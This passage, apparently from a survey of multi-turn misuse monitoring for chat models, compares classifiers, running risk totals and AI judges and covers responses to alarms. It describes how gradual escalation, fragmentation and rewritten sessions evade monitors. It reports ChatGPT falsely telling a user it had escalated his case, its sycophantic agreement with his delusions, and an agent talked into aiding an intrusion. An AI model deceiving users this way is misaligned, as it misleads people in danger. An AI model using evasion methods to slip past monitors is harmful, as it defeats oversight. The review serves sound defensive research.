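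The permanent refusal is the most questionable part of the design. Removing it raised the attack success rate only from 1.6% to 5.2%. Its effect on harmless users is unknown, because Ma and colleagues measured unnecessary refusals only on single messages. On that test, THRD raised the unnecessary refusal rate by 2.8 percentage points for both models, mostly because of words such as "kill" in harmless requests. If THRD wrongly refused 1% of harmless messages and the errors were independent, about 18% of harmless 20-turn sessions would end in a lockout. THRD also took 15 to 22 seconds per turn on a single consumer graphics card, which is too slow for most chat services.

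### Limits on the total information released

A monitor can also add up what the user has received, regardless of how suspicious the messages look. Differential privacy is a well-developed method for this. An organization that answers statistical questions about confidential records adds random noise to each answer, so that including or removing any one person's record changes the probability of a given answer by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*. A smaller *ε* gives more privacy.

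These losses add up, so after *k* answers with independent noise, the guarantee weakens to a factor of *e*^(*kε*). If *ε* is 0.1, twenty answers bring the total to 2.0, which allows a factor of about 7.4. The organization can therefore set a total privacy budget and stop answering when it runs out.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to dangerous knowledge in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. They measure how much an answer increases a user's confidence in a prohibited conclusion. If each answer leaks at most *ε*, then

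total leakage after *k* answers ≤ *kε* + a term for dependence between the answers.

The extra term covers cases where answers reveal more together than separately. It is zero if the answers are independent given what the user already believes.

Glukhov and colleagues propose staying within the limit by withholding answers at random. Suppose an operator allows a total leakage of 0.5 over ten questions and the extra term is zero. Each answer may then leak 0.05 on average. If the worst answer would leak 0.5, the system can give a real answer only 10% of the time and must otherwise return nothing. A harmless user whose questions fall under this rule also loses 90% of the answers. Glukhov and colleagues show that any method with such a guarantee limits how useful the model can be, because the same knowledge serves both harmless and harmful purposes.

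The calculation assumes that the operator can't see what the user learned in other conversations, so every answer has to meet the strict limit. An operator with a reliable record for each user could apply a looser limit to the first few answers. The comparison with privacy is imperfect because an organization knows which records it has to protect, whereas a chat company has to guess what the user already knows and how much each answer adds.

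Budgets are easier to apply to personal data, where a program can list the items. Panjwani (2026), in *CAMP*, describes a running total for personal details that users reveal to a chat model. Each type of detail has a weight *w*, and the total is

Σ *w*(1 + *αd*),

where *d* is the number of other types already disclosed in the session and *α* sets how much combinations matter. A name and a salary each have a weight of 0.60, a location 0.50 and an employer 0.30. Together they add up to 2.0, but if *α* is 0.2, the total is 3.2. When the total reaches the limit, CAMP replaces the real details in the conversation history with invented ones before sending it to the model, then restores the originals in the reply. The user can carry on as before, which is a much milder response than a refusal. Panjwani tested it on only four invented conversations.

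*PlanTwin* (2026) tested disclosure budgets in a system where a remote AI model plans tasks using limited descriptions of private files and other objects. Each object had its own budget, which carried over through 58 tasks. The system excluded eight objects whose budgets had run out, but the quality score for the plans fell only from 0.773 to 0.767. A strict budget can evidently have little effect on quality when the planner doesn't need every detail. Someone asking a chemistry question usually does need the specific answer, so a strict budget would probably reduce the quality of answers more.

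A budget also shouldn't count the same information twice. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that adds noise to each private value once, stores the result and returns it whenever someone asks again, so repeated questions reveal nothing new. A chat company could similarly count only the new information in each reply.

A running risk total has to be able to trigger a response early in the conversation. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) tracked how AI agents leaked protected information over 20 turns. Of 311 first-time disclosures, 188 happened between the first turn and the third, and 88 happened after the fifth. A risk budget that took effect at turn 10 would have come too late for most of them. These leaks were between agents, so the timing could differ when a person gradually steers a chat model.

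### Adding up evidence across sessions

A risk total that resets each session can't detect a plan spread over several days. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers persuaded an AI agent over many sessions that it was doing authorized security testing. The agent then carried out roughly 80% to 90% of the intrusion.

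The easiest approach is to carry the decaying sum or CUSUM over from one session to the next. But heavy users then have more chances to set off an alarm by accident. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions and the errors are independent, someone with 500 harmless sessions a year has about a 39% chance of at least one flag. Requiring three flags reduces this to about 1.4%, but that rule doesn't do much for people like the nurse, whose false alarms recur.

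Storing suspicious messages preserves more information than storing a number. Azarafrooz compared three ways to use past sessions in 26 simulated attacks, most of which spanned 20 to 40 sessions. One AI judge read each session separately, another read the complete log, and a third read a memory of up to 50 messages that a program had selected as the most unusual.

On the original attacks, the judges caught 26, 23 and 25 of the 26, respectively. Azarafrooz then had another model rewrite the sessions to look like authorized work while keeping the details needed for the attack. The judge of single sessions now caught 14, the judge with the full log 13, and the judge with the 50-message memory 19. The full log took up less than 15% of what the model could read at once, so the judge hadn't run out of room. Harmless material seems to have distracted it, since it missed six attacks the judge of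 single sessions still caught.

These results tentatively favor a small, selective memory. With 26 attacks, the difference between 19 and 14 could easily be chance, and every judge was a Claude model. The judge with the 50-message memory flagged three of the 14 harmless cases that resembled attacks, but none of the 14 ordinary ones. A reviewer can read the stored messages to see why the monitor raised an alarm, which a total of 0.55 wouldn't show.

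### New accounts, shared accounts and privacy rules

An account-level total works only if the account corresponds to a person. Requiring a phone number or a payment card makes it harder to start again with a new account but excludes some people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

Starting again in a new account helps less with gradual escalation than with fragmentation, because the chat model no longer has the earlier conversation. To continue the letter to the neighbour, the user would have to paste in the existing draft, which would show even a per-message classifier much more of the threat. Someone collecting separate facts has no draft to paste in, so neither a running total nor a memory for each account would connect questions asked from different accounts.

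Shared accounts cause the opposite error. A school may give a whole class one login, and an app may send thousands of customers' messages to a chat company through a single account. Adding up such an account's scores combines the behavior of strangers, and a busy account will eventually pass almost any fixed limit. The app's developer could send an anonymous code for each customer, so the company can keep separate totals without knowing anyone's name.

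The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation limits how long a company can keep the evidence, because it allows personal data to be kept only for as long as its purpose requires. A risk score linked to an identifiable user counts as personal data even after the company has deleted the messages behind it. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, which could include closing an account that someone needs for work. Under some business customers' contracts, the provider doesn't store their conversations at all.

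These rules don't forbid account-level totals, since preventing abuse can be a legitimate reason to process data. But they do require a company to decide how long to keep its scores. A company that deletes them after 30 days can't detect a pattern that takes six months to emerge, but keeping them for years creates a record of suspicion about many people who did nothing wrong. Storing only scores reveals less about a person than storing messages, but makes it harder for the user to challenge a mistaken total.

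## How the three kinds of monitor compare

The table compares per-message classifiers, trajectory-level monitors and cumulative-risk accounting, using figures from tests in the last three sections. Those tests used different conversations, so the table can't show which monitor would do best on the same traffic.

| | Per-message classifier | Trajectory-level monitor | Cumulative-risk accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
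| Catches gradual escalation | Only if one message or reply contains the harm | Often, but results vary widely | Only if the message scores rise |
| Catches fragmentation | Rarely | Sometimes, within one session | Sometimes, across sessions, if it stores content |
| Catches persistence | Has a new chance at each attempt | Yes, if it reads the refusals | Yes, if the attempts score high enough |
| Turns to detection | Immediate or never | About four in one test | Usually several |
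| False alarms in tests | 0.05% to 0.07% of queries | 2.8% to 16.6% of harmless sessions | 1.2% to 7.9% of harmless sessions |
| Added computing | From under 1% to about 24% of the chat model's own | Small with a stored state, large if a judge rereads everything | Almost none beyond the classifier |
| Stored data | None needed | Transcript or state, until the session ends | Scores or selected messages, sometimes for months |
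| Explaining an alarm | Show the message | Show the transcript and any reasons the judge gives | Show the scores, which reveal little about the harm |

The false-alarm rates are especially hard to compare. The rate for per-message classifiers is per query, and a session can contain many queries. It also includes some correct refusals. The 16.6% rate comes from TurnGate, which used harmless test dialogues designed to resemble harmful ones.

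Detection times aren't comparable either. DeepContext's average of 4.24 turns is the time from the start of the conversation to detection, while Yan and colleagues report detection 1.11 turns before the model complied.

Running totals are well suited to catching persistence because every suspicious attempt adds to the total. In Corll's formula, the bonus for near-identical requests is as large as the alarm threshold, so repetition alone can set off an alarm. Fragmentation is harder to catch. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that detectors that score single prompts missed it, while defenses that keep a record of earlier queries showed promise.

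An AI judge can explain its alarm, but the explanation may be wrong. In *ObjexMT* (2025), six AI systems read multi-turn attacks and tried to name the user's hidden objective. They were 15 to 20 percentage points less accurate on conversations with five or six user messages than on those with one or two, yet remained confident. Accuracy recovered in longer conversations, where users often restated their aim. An operator could ask the judge to quote the turns behind its verdict so a reviewer can check them.

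Mishra and colleagues propose a structured record for each alarm. In their example, a score of 0.61 consists of 0.28 from topic drift, 0.22 from disclosures and 0.11 from a decline in refusals. This breakdown is easy to follow, but it applies to their weighted sum, which did barely better than guessing. Their trained network needs a separate method to estimate how much each signal contributed.

### When a monitor is only counting turns

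A monitor can score very well on a badly constructed test without detecting any harm. *CoSafe* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,400 three-turn attack dialogues in which the last question refers back to something mentioned earlier. A later public collection of 1,800 sessions builds on this work, with 750 sessions of gradual escalation that all have three user turns and 1,050 comparison sessions that all have one. A monitor that only counts user turns can therefore separate the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0.

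The weighted sum by Mishra and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.9999 on this collection. They then replaced the one-turn sessions with 132 ordinary three-turn conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats shared by ChatGPT users. The AUROC fell to 0.083, so the formula ranked an ordinary conversation as riskier than an attack about 92% of the time. This happened because the formula raises the risk score when the subject changes, and ordinary users changed the subject more than the attackers did. In another check, with a threshold set on the CoSafe collection, the formula flagged all 120 ordinary conversations.

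A second problem with the one-turn sessions is that many of them are direct attacks. GPT-4o-mini, judging the full transcripts, scored only 0.659 on the collection, but it may have been right to rate a blunt attack as no less harmful than a gradual one. A monitor scores higher on this test if it tells the two kinds of attack apart, which isn't what an operator needs.

Length can also affect a score through measurements that don't mention it. The AUROC of the path measurements by Ozmen and Majumdar, for example, fell from 0.99 to at most 0.70 at equal length. To estimate how much of the original signal came from length, they convert each AUROC into a distance between the two groups, measured in standard deviations:

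*d*′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 3.35 for the original result and 0.74 for the result at equal length. If length and shape contribute independently, the squares of their distances add up. Length then accounts for (3.35² − 0.74²) ÷ 3.35², or about 95%, of the squared distance. The independence is an assumption, and the two results come from different subsets of the conversations, so the 95% is only a rough estimate.

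The small remaining signal appeared early. After four turns, the path measurements still had an AUROC of 0.65, while Llama Guard 4 had fallen to 0.49. But the comparison is unfair because Llama Guard is designed to recognize harmful content, not to predict which attacks will succeed. Ozmen and Majumdar sensibly recommend that researchers publish results with and without equalizing lengths.

Tests also use different definitions of harmful. Hu and colleagues point out that some datasets count every attempted attack as harmful, while others count only successful ones. A monitor that flags a failed attack therefore scores a correct detection on the first kind of dataset and a false alarm on the second.

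### CRA-Bench

Mishra and colleagues built CRA-Bench to remove the length problem. Each of its 1,200 sessions has eight user turns, and the harmless sessions cover the same topics as the harmful ones. The harmful half includes fragmentation, softening refusals, and users piecing together facts about a person. A larger version with 2,000 sessions adds role-play attacks and attacks that bury a harmful request among harmless ones.

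They also trained a monitor called CRA-Net, a recurrent network like DeepContext but much smaller, with about 52,000 parameters. It receives eight numbers per turn instead of the text of the conversation. These include the drift, disclosure and refusal signals, the length of the reply and the score from a per-message filter. Training included a penalty for relying on the length of the session.

CRA-Net had an AUROC of 0.993 on the first version of the benchmark. But a program had assembled those sessions from a small set of templates, which the network could have learned. When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the text, the AUROC fell to 0.829. A variant with a second penalty, for revealing which kind of attack a session contained, scored 0.919 on both versions, which was worse than the original network on the templates but better on the paraphrases.

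Corll's test shows another effect of assembled data. Raising one setting from 0.375 to 0.400 increased detection from 77.4% to 89.8%, because a group of sessions with the same score crossed the threshold together. Real attacks would vary more, so the improvement would probably be more gradual.

General models did better than CRA-Net on CRA-Bench without any training for it. With the full transcript, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.996 and Qwen3Guard 0.992 on the larger version, and GPT-4o-mini scored 1.000 on both smaller versions. These high scores are probably due more to the benchmark than to the models, because Llama Guard missed nearly all the harmful dialogues in the TurnGate test. The harmful sessions in CRA-Bench must be much easier to recognize, perhaps because their text is more openly harmful.

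The monitors' scores differed more when Mishra and colleagues tested them on 750 CoSafe attacks and 222 ordinary ShareGPT conversations, all with three user turns. Qwen3Guard scored 0.997, CRA-Net scored 0.919 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695. The synthetic sessions alone would have given an operator no reason to prefer Qwen3Guard to Llama Guard.

These attacks are largely machine-written, although Mishra and colleagues describe them as human-written. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 expand single harmful prompts into dialogues and edited them by hand only when GPT-4's safeguards interfered. Because the test compares these attacks with real people's conversations, a monitor could do well partly by detecting where a conversation came from. For example, CRA-Net receives the length of each reply, which could easily differ between the two sources.

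A monitor with a high AUROC can also miss most attacks if its threshold is too high. With a threshold chosen on synthetic sessions, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the CoSafe attacks and flagged 1.8% of the ordinary conversations. It scored most attacks higher than most ordinary conversations, but most of the attacks still scored below the threshold.

One of the results for Qwen3Guard must be a mistake. Mishra and colleagues report that catching 90% of the attacks would mean flagging every ordinary conversation. But with its AUROC of 0.997, some threshold must catch at least 90% of the attacks while flagging no more than about 6% of ordinary conversations.

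To test CRA-Net on unfamiliar attacks, it was trained on four kinds and tested on the fifth. Across the five choices of held-out attack, the variant with the second penalty averaged 0.647. Its ranking was perfect for softening refusals (1.000) but mostly backwards for fragmentation (0.259). The original network averaged 0.384 when trained on two kinds of attack and 0.628 when trained on four, so more variety probably helps. But operators shouldn't expect CRA-Net to detect a kind of attack absent from its training.

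CRA-Net is also slower than its network's speed suggests. The network needs only 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn session, but calculating its inputs takes 73 milliseconds per turn. This rises to 1,743 milliseconds in a 128-turn session, because the software recalculates the signals over the growing conversation. By comparison, the small version of Llama Guard 3 processed a whole eight-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds.

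Mishra and colleagues estimate that the GPT-4o-mini judge costs about $0.0003 per session, or about $300 for a million sessions. At that price, it's hard to agree with them that cost rules out deployment at even moderate scale. Judging after every turn would cost several times more, but could still cost less than paying people to review false alarms. Their objections about delay and privacy are stronger, since the judge takes one to three seconds and using it means sending private conversations to another company.

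### From a benchmark to a million sessions

About half of the sessions in a typical benchmark are harmful, but on a public service the share may be closer to one in 10,000. Suppose a service has a million sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions and flags 1% of harmless ones. The monitor raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct.

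If the monitor flags only 0.01% of harmless sessions, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and nearly half of all its alarms are correct. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them would take about 16 person-hours a day instead of 840.

The general formula for precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is

precision = *πd* ÷ [*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*],

where *π* is the share of sessions that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful sessions caught and *f* the false-positive rate. When harmful sessions are rare, half the alarms are correct only if *f* is about as small as *πd*, which is 0.009% in this example. Improving detection from 90% to 100% would add ten correct alarms a day and leave all 9,999 false ones.

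Corll reports a precision of 81.5% and considers the monitor specific enough for production use. But 5.5% of the test sessions were attacks, a much larger share than on the service in the example. With the same detection and false-positive rates, that service would get 91 correct alarms and about 12,000 false ones, a precision of 0.8%. The monitor by Hu and colleagues had a precision of 95.9% in its test, but on this service it would catch 92 harmful sessions and flag about 28,000 harmless ones.

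F1 has the same weakness because it includes precision. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) concludes that an operator can learn little about deployment from F1 on a benchmark. It recommends setting the threshold on harmless traffic alone, which keeps the false-positive rate constant regardless of how rare misuse is.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.879. With a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every correct one when attacks made up 2% of cases. If attacks made up 0.1% of cases, it would raise an estimated 250 or so false alarms for every correct one. Another detector, with an AUROC of 0.936, had better precision, but its threshold was also meant to catch 80% of attacks and caught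 only 68% in the test.

Three of the detectors flagged harmless cases more often when they resembled attacks. A service for chemists or crime novelists would therefore probably have a higher false alarm rate than the one measured on a general benchmark, even if its users were no more dangerous.

Some monitors can't reach a low enough false-positive rate at any threshold. Suppose an AI judge rates conversations from 1 to 5 and gives 0.5% of harmless ones a 5. Even if the operator acts only on 5s, it will get about 5,000 false alarms per million sessions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* calls this a saturation floor. A judge that gives finer scores might avoid it, but only if those scores distinguish the most suspicious conversations from each other.

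Small changes to a threshold can also have large effects. Mishra and colleagues first used the larger benchmark to set the CRA-Net variant's threshold at 0.476, and the variant flagged all 1,000 ShareGPT conversations. They then used those conversations to choose a new threshold of 0.492. With that threshold, the variant flagged none of the conversations and still caught every harmful session in the benchmark's test set.

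They recommend this threshold for deployment, but the evidence for it is thin. They chose it using the same 1,000 conversations on which they counted false alarms. Even with fresh conversations, zero false alarms in 1,000 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 per million. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, an operator would need about 30,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms. Even Corll's test, with 10,066 harmless sessions, was too small for that.

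### Users who adapt to the monitor

A monitor's results can vary widely between tests even when users don't adapt to it. The monitor that missed 87.9% of successful attacks in Pratap and colleagues' test had a 93% success rate in its developers' own test. Nobody had designed the attacks in the later test to evade it.

The comparison isn't exact. The original description didn't specify how to add up the evidence, so Pratap and colleagues supplied their own version of CUSUM, and half of their runs scored messages by keyword. They also report a false-positive rate of 15.1%, but it seems to have been measured on failed attacks rather than harmless chats. Even so, it is discouraging that the monitor flagged failed attacks slightly more often than successful ones, which do the damage.

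Attacks are even harder to detect when they adapt. The automated attacks on TurnGate succeeded more than twice as often after five rounds as after one. When attacks were spread over many sessions, every judge caught fewer of them after a model had rewritten the sessions.

Anthropic's final filter system has the best record against people who adapt their attacks, because paid testers found only one serious weakness in it. But that test covered a few kinds of dangerous knowledge, not escalation in general.

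There is less evidence for running totals. Corll acknowledges that users can get around fixed text patterns but gives no measurements. Mishra and colleagues describe a test with sessions altered to evade their monitor, but they don't report the results. Until someone publishes such results, an operator should treat the detection rates for running totals as upper estimates.

### Which combination suits which service

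The operator of a large general chatbot can't afford to have people check 10,000 false alarms a day, but it can have another monitor check them. Suppose the first monitor works as in the example above, and an AI judge then reads only the transcripts it flags, about 10,000 of the million. If the judge also catches 90% of harmful sessions and flags 1% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, the pair catches 81 of the 100 harmful sessions and raises about 100 false alarms.

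The errors won't be fully independent, because the harmless sessions that reach the judge already look suspicious. The real number of false alarms would therefore be higher than an estimate that assumes independence, and the operator has to measure it on flagged sessions rather than ordinary traffic.

The first monitor also has to be sensitive to escalation, because the judge reads only the conversations that monitor flags. A per-message classifier would never flag the letter to the neighbour, but CUSUM would flag it at turn 7, and the judge could then read the whole letter. Combining CUSUM with a judge makes sense for most large services, along with a reply classifier for subjects such as biological weapons, where a single answer can do great damage. The reply classifier should act on its own, without waiting for a running total.

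For a specialist service in chemistry or cybersecurity, a monitor like TurnGate is a better fit, since the main risk is that the user collects enough information to cause harm. Its training data should include examples from the service's own subject, because TurnGate did much worse on subjects it hadn't trained on. A memory for each account would help detect harmful requests that are split across sessions. This memory is easier to justify here than on a general chatbot, because the service can verify its customers and agree with them on what it stores.

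A companion app needs a judge that reads the whole conversation, because neither a per-message classifier nor TurnGate is suited to detecting encouragement of self-harm that builds up gradually. The app has less reason to keep risk scores for months, since they would amount to a record of its users' mental health.

For business customers whose contracts forbid storing conversations, the provider can still keep a running total or a compact state in memory while a session is open and delete it at the end. The provider then cannot detect a plan spread over several days, so it may want to restrict the most dangerous subjects more tightly for these customers.

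A bank's assistant needs much less monitoring. It has no reason to help with a letter to a neighbour, so a per-message classifier that checks whether each request is about banking would stop the conversation at the first turn. Some users will get past the classifier by phrasing unrelated requests as banking questions, but the bank can add a transcript judge if it finds many such cases in its logs.

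## What to do when a monitor raises an alarm

An alarm protects people only if it leads to a response, which can range from a second check that the user never notices to a call to the police. In two well-documented cases involving ChatGPT, warning signs led to no effective response.

### Allan Brooks

In May 2025 ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. Brooks wasn't trying to get around any safeguard. The conversation ran to more than a million words over 300 hours, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025).

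Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed the transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). He ran some of them through classifiers that OpenAI and MIT had developed that March to study users' emotional well-being. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, in a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers labeled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique.

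Adler applied the classifiers himself, months too late for these flags to help. OpenAI had released the classifiers publicly without committing to use them in ChatGPT, and according to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, it hadn't said whether it did. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". The percentages show that OpenAI had a relevant tool, but not how well it would have singled out Brooks, since ChatGPT also agrees with many people who are in no danger.

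Brooks eventually raised the alarm himself by asking ChatGPT to report its behavior to OpenAI. It answered that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", and a few hours later it said that the conversation was awaiting human review. Both claims were false. ChatGPT could not start a review or see whether an automatic flag existed, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler. A false promise like this can itself do harm, because a user who thinks that staff are already looking into a case has less reason to seek help elsewhere.

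Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team and described severe psychological harm. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. When he asked for OpenAI's safety or legal team, he received a generic message about chatbots making mistakes. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and begun encouraging breaks during long sessions.

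### The Raine lawsuit

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but didn't end them. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, says in its *Litigation Case Study* that self-harm flags for his account increased tenfold. These are allegations, not court findings.

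OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the court in November 2025 that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he first used ChatGPT.

Both accounts of the alarms could be accurate. If ChatGPT kept recommending help while the flags multiplied, the response changed little as the evidence grew. A hotline number is a reasonable answer to a first warning sign, but after dozens of warnings an operator has good reason to try something else.

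On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco Superior Court judge grouped the suit with 11 others against OpenAI, including one by Brooks. The order paused all 12 until a judge took charge of the group (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI had supported the grouping and Matthew Raine had opposed it. In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

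### Matching the response to the evidence

When harmful sessions are rare, most alarms concern innocent users, so the cost to them has to count in the choice of response. Let *p* be the share of alarms that are correct, *B* the harm that a response prevents in a harmful session, and *C* the harm it does in a harmless one. On average, the response does more good than harm if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

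If 1% of alarms are correct, *B* has to be more than 99 times as large as *C*. A second automatic check easily meets this condition, but closing an account often doesn't. If the second check raises the share of correct alarms to half, *B* only has to be larger than *C*. An operator can therefore start with a mild response and use what it learns to decide whether a stricter one is justified. But if a reply would complete a very serious harm, *B* is so large that the operator should block the reply immediately.

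### Responses during the conversation

The mildest response is to have a new copy of the model judge the latest request. The application gives it the policy, the request and any document the user is working on, but not the earlier conversation. Given the full draft of the letter to the neighbour, the new copy would probably recognize the threat. An innocent user would notice only a short delay. However, without context, a harmless request can look bad, such as "How do I kill it?" from someone whose computer program has frozen, so a refusal by the new copy should lead to another check rather than a block.

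Brooks's recovery offers some informal support for this approach. He broke free of his delusions with help from Google's Gemini, which had played no part in the previous three weeks. The fresh start may have mattered more than the choice of chatbot. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that Gemini was one of the models that encouraged the simulated user's delusions. Adler suggests nudging users to start new chats, which would remove the build-up for the chat model as well.

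The operator can also restate the policy to the model. The warnings described earlier, which a small model adds to users' messages, made multi-turn attacks much less successful. Anthropic can also add a reminder to the user's message in long conversations to help Claude remember its instructions, according to the company's published instructions for Claude's apps in late 2025. A mistaken reminder does little damage, though it may make the model stiff or suspicious toward an innocent user.

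Limiting the reply goes a step further. The middle level of Ma and colleagues' scoring system does this, and OpenAI announced a similar approach on 30 October 2026. When recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious about giving information that someone could misuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). This uses evidence from several sessions without refusing every request. But an innocent user gets a vaguer answer, and may not know why unless ChatGPT explains.

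The model can also stop encouraging the next step. *AI craziness mitigation efforts* lists advice from Adler that includes making chatbots slower to ask follow-up questions. In the example of the letter to the neighbour, this would at least keep the model from offering to make the next draft firmer.

### Asking about the purpose

If the evidence is unclear, the model can ask what the user wants the information for. *Useless but Safe?* found that such clarifications make the model more useful but also slightly less safe. An innocent user can answer with very little effort, but so can a dishonest one, as GAO's investigators seem to have shown with their false pretext.

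The answer is more useful if the company can check it. Anthropic reviews organizations before giving them access to Mythos 5.2. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behavior and other signals, and adults it mistakes for teenagers can prove their age through a company called Persona. A false alarm is then more than a moment's annoyance, because an adult has to provide personal information to get the normal service back.

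A sensible compromise is to let a stated purpose that nobody can verify affect the response to mild requests, but not to the most dangerous ones. For example, a novelist's explanation could justify a menacing letter in a story, but not working instructions for a weapon.

### Ending the session

Ending a session prevents the user from trying again with the same build-up. Ma and colleagues make refusal permanent for this reason, arguing that reconsidering later messages would only give an attacker chances to find one that gets through. But as reported earlier, their system kept most of its protection when they removed this rule.

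OpenAI's October announcement also covers automatically ending chats when someone appears to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. In November, the company announced further interventions against child sexual abuse, which it says interrupt harmful behavior and direct people to help (*Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end chats in August 2025, but only as a last resort against persistent abuse and mainly out of concern for the model's possible welfare. Users could start a new chat immediately, and Anthropic instructed Claude not to end chats with people who might be about to hurt themselves or others.

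A user asking for chemistry instructions loses time and perhaps some work if the chat is ended by mistake, but someone in distress could lose the only conversation they are having about it. Ending the chat could harm that person even when the alarm is correct. A companion app should therefore offer a way to reach a person before it closes the chat, and should probably keep the chat open while the user does so.

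### Human review

A human reviewer can notice things that an automatic monitor misses, and can contact the user or bring in an expert. But OpenAI has estimated that more than a million users show suicidal intent in their chats each week, according to researchers at Stanford University. Reviewing one conversation per user, at five minutes each, would take more than 2,000 full-time reviewers.

OpenAI therefore investigates only a limited subset of cases in depth. According to its *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026, these are cases with signs of potentially serious harm. The investigation uses structured criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases.

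OpenAI has also used a model to review conversations and explain what it flags. In one example, the assistant warned a user against asking for money, then wrote a polished message asking someone for a gift card, a minor case of a model becoming less cautious during a conversation. In another, a user waited hours for something the assistant had promised to deliver. A similar review might have caught ChatGPT's false promises to Brooks.

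Brooks's experience suggests that adding people isn't enough. His emails reached a human team, but nobody passed them to staff who could act on them. A support team needs instructions for recognizing cases like his and someone to send them to. The main harm of a false alarm at this stage is that a stranger reads a conversation the user thought was private.

### Suspending accounts and notifying others

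Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account if ChatGPT ends several of its chats over signs of violence. This is a simple form of cumulative-risk accounting that counts ended chats instead of calculating a score. A pause is easier to justify than a ban because the company can undo it, but it still hurts someone who needs the account for work. It also does little against a user who can open another account, and it may come too late, as one company's account lock did in GAO's test.

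OpenAI may refer a user to the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It applies this standard flexibly because a user may not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. The company made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Constantin, but its announcement gives no breakdown. Based on the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had a year earlier, that is about one referral for every four million users. The standard is evidently strict, but we can't tell whether it is too strict or not strict enough without knowing how many referrals were justified.

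Suicidal users are a different matter. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI said in September 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. Police involvement can also be dangerous for a person in crisis. Nolan describes Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with schizoaffective disorder who told ChatGPT in April 2025 that he planned to provoke officers into shooting him. Its first replies appeared to encourage his anger, and its safety filters reacted only later. His father called the police that day, hoping for a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot and killed him.

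Parents are another possible contact. Since July 2026, OpenAI has notified parents with accounts linked to their child's when it bans the child over violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off ChatGPT*). It is also working on alerts for temporary pauses. A mistaken alert could damage a teenager's trust in both the chatbot and the parent, or expose something the teenager had good reason to keep private.

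Alerts can also fail to arrive. In Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, but received no alerts. OpenAI's system may give more weight to a longer history, which these accounts lacked, but a parent who relies on alerts is unlikely to expect that. The institute reasonably worries that such a feature gives parents false confidence.

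### What else the companies changed

OpenAI has made the most visible changes. Besides improving its models, it introduced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, users the system estimates to be under 18 automatically get this version, which has stronger protections and additional parental controls. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and found that some protections held, such as refusing explicit sexual roleplay, while others failed or got worse.

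Anthropic has added a classifier to its Claude.ai service that looks for signs of suicide or self-harm risk and displays a banner with crisis resources. The user can ignore the banner, so a false alarm does almost no harm. Google has deployed probes in Gemini, but the published tests covered requests for help with cyberattacks, so they are little guide to how well the probes would work with distressed users.

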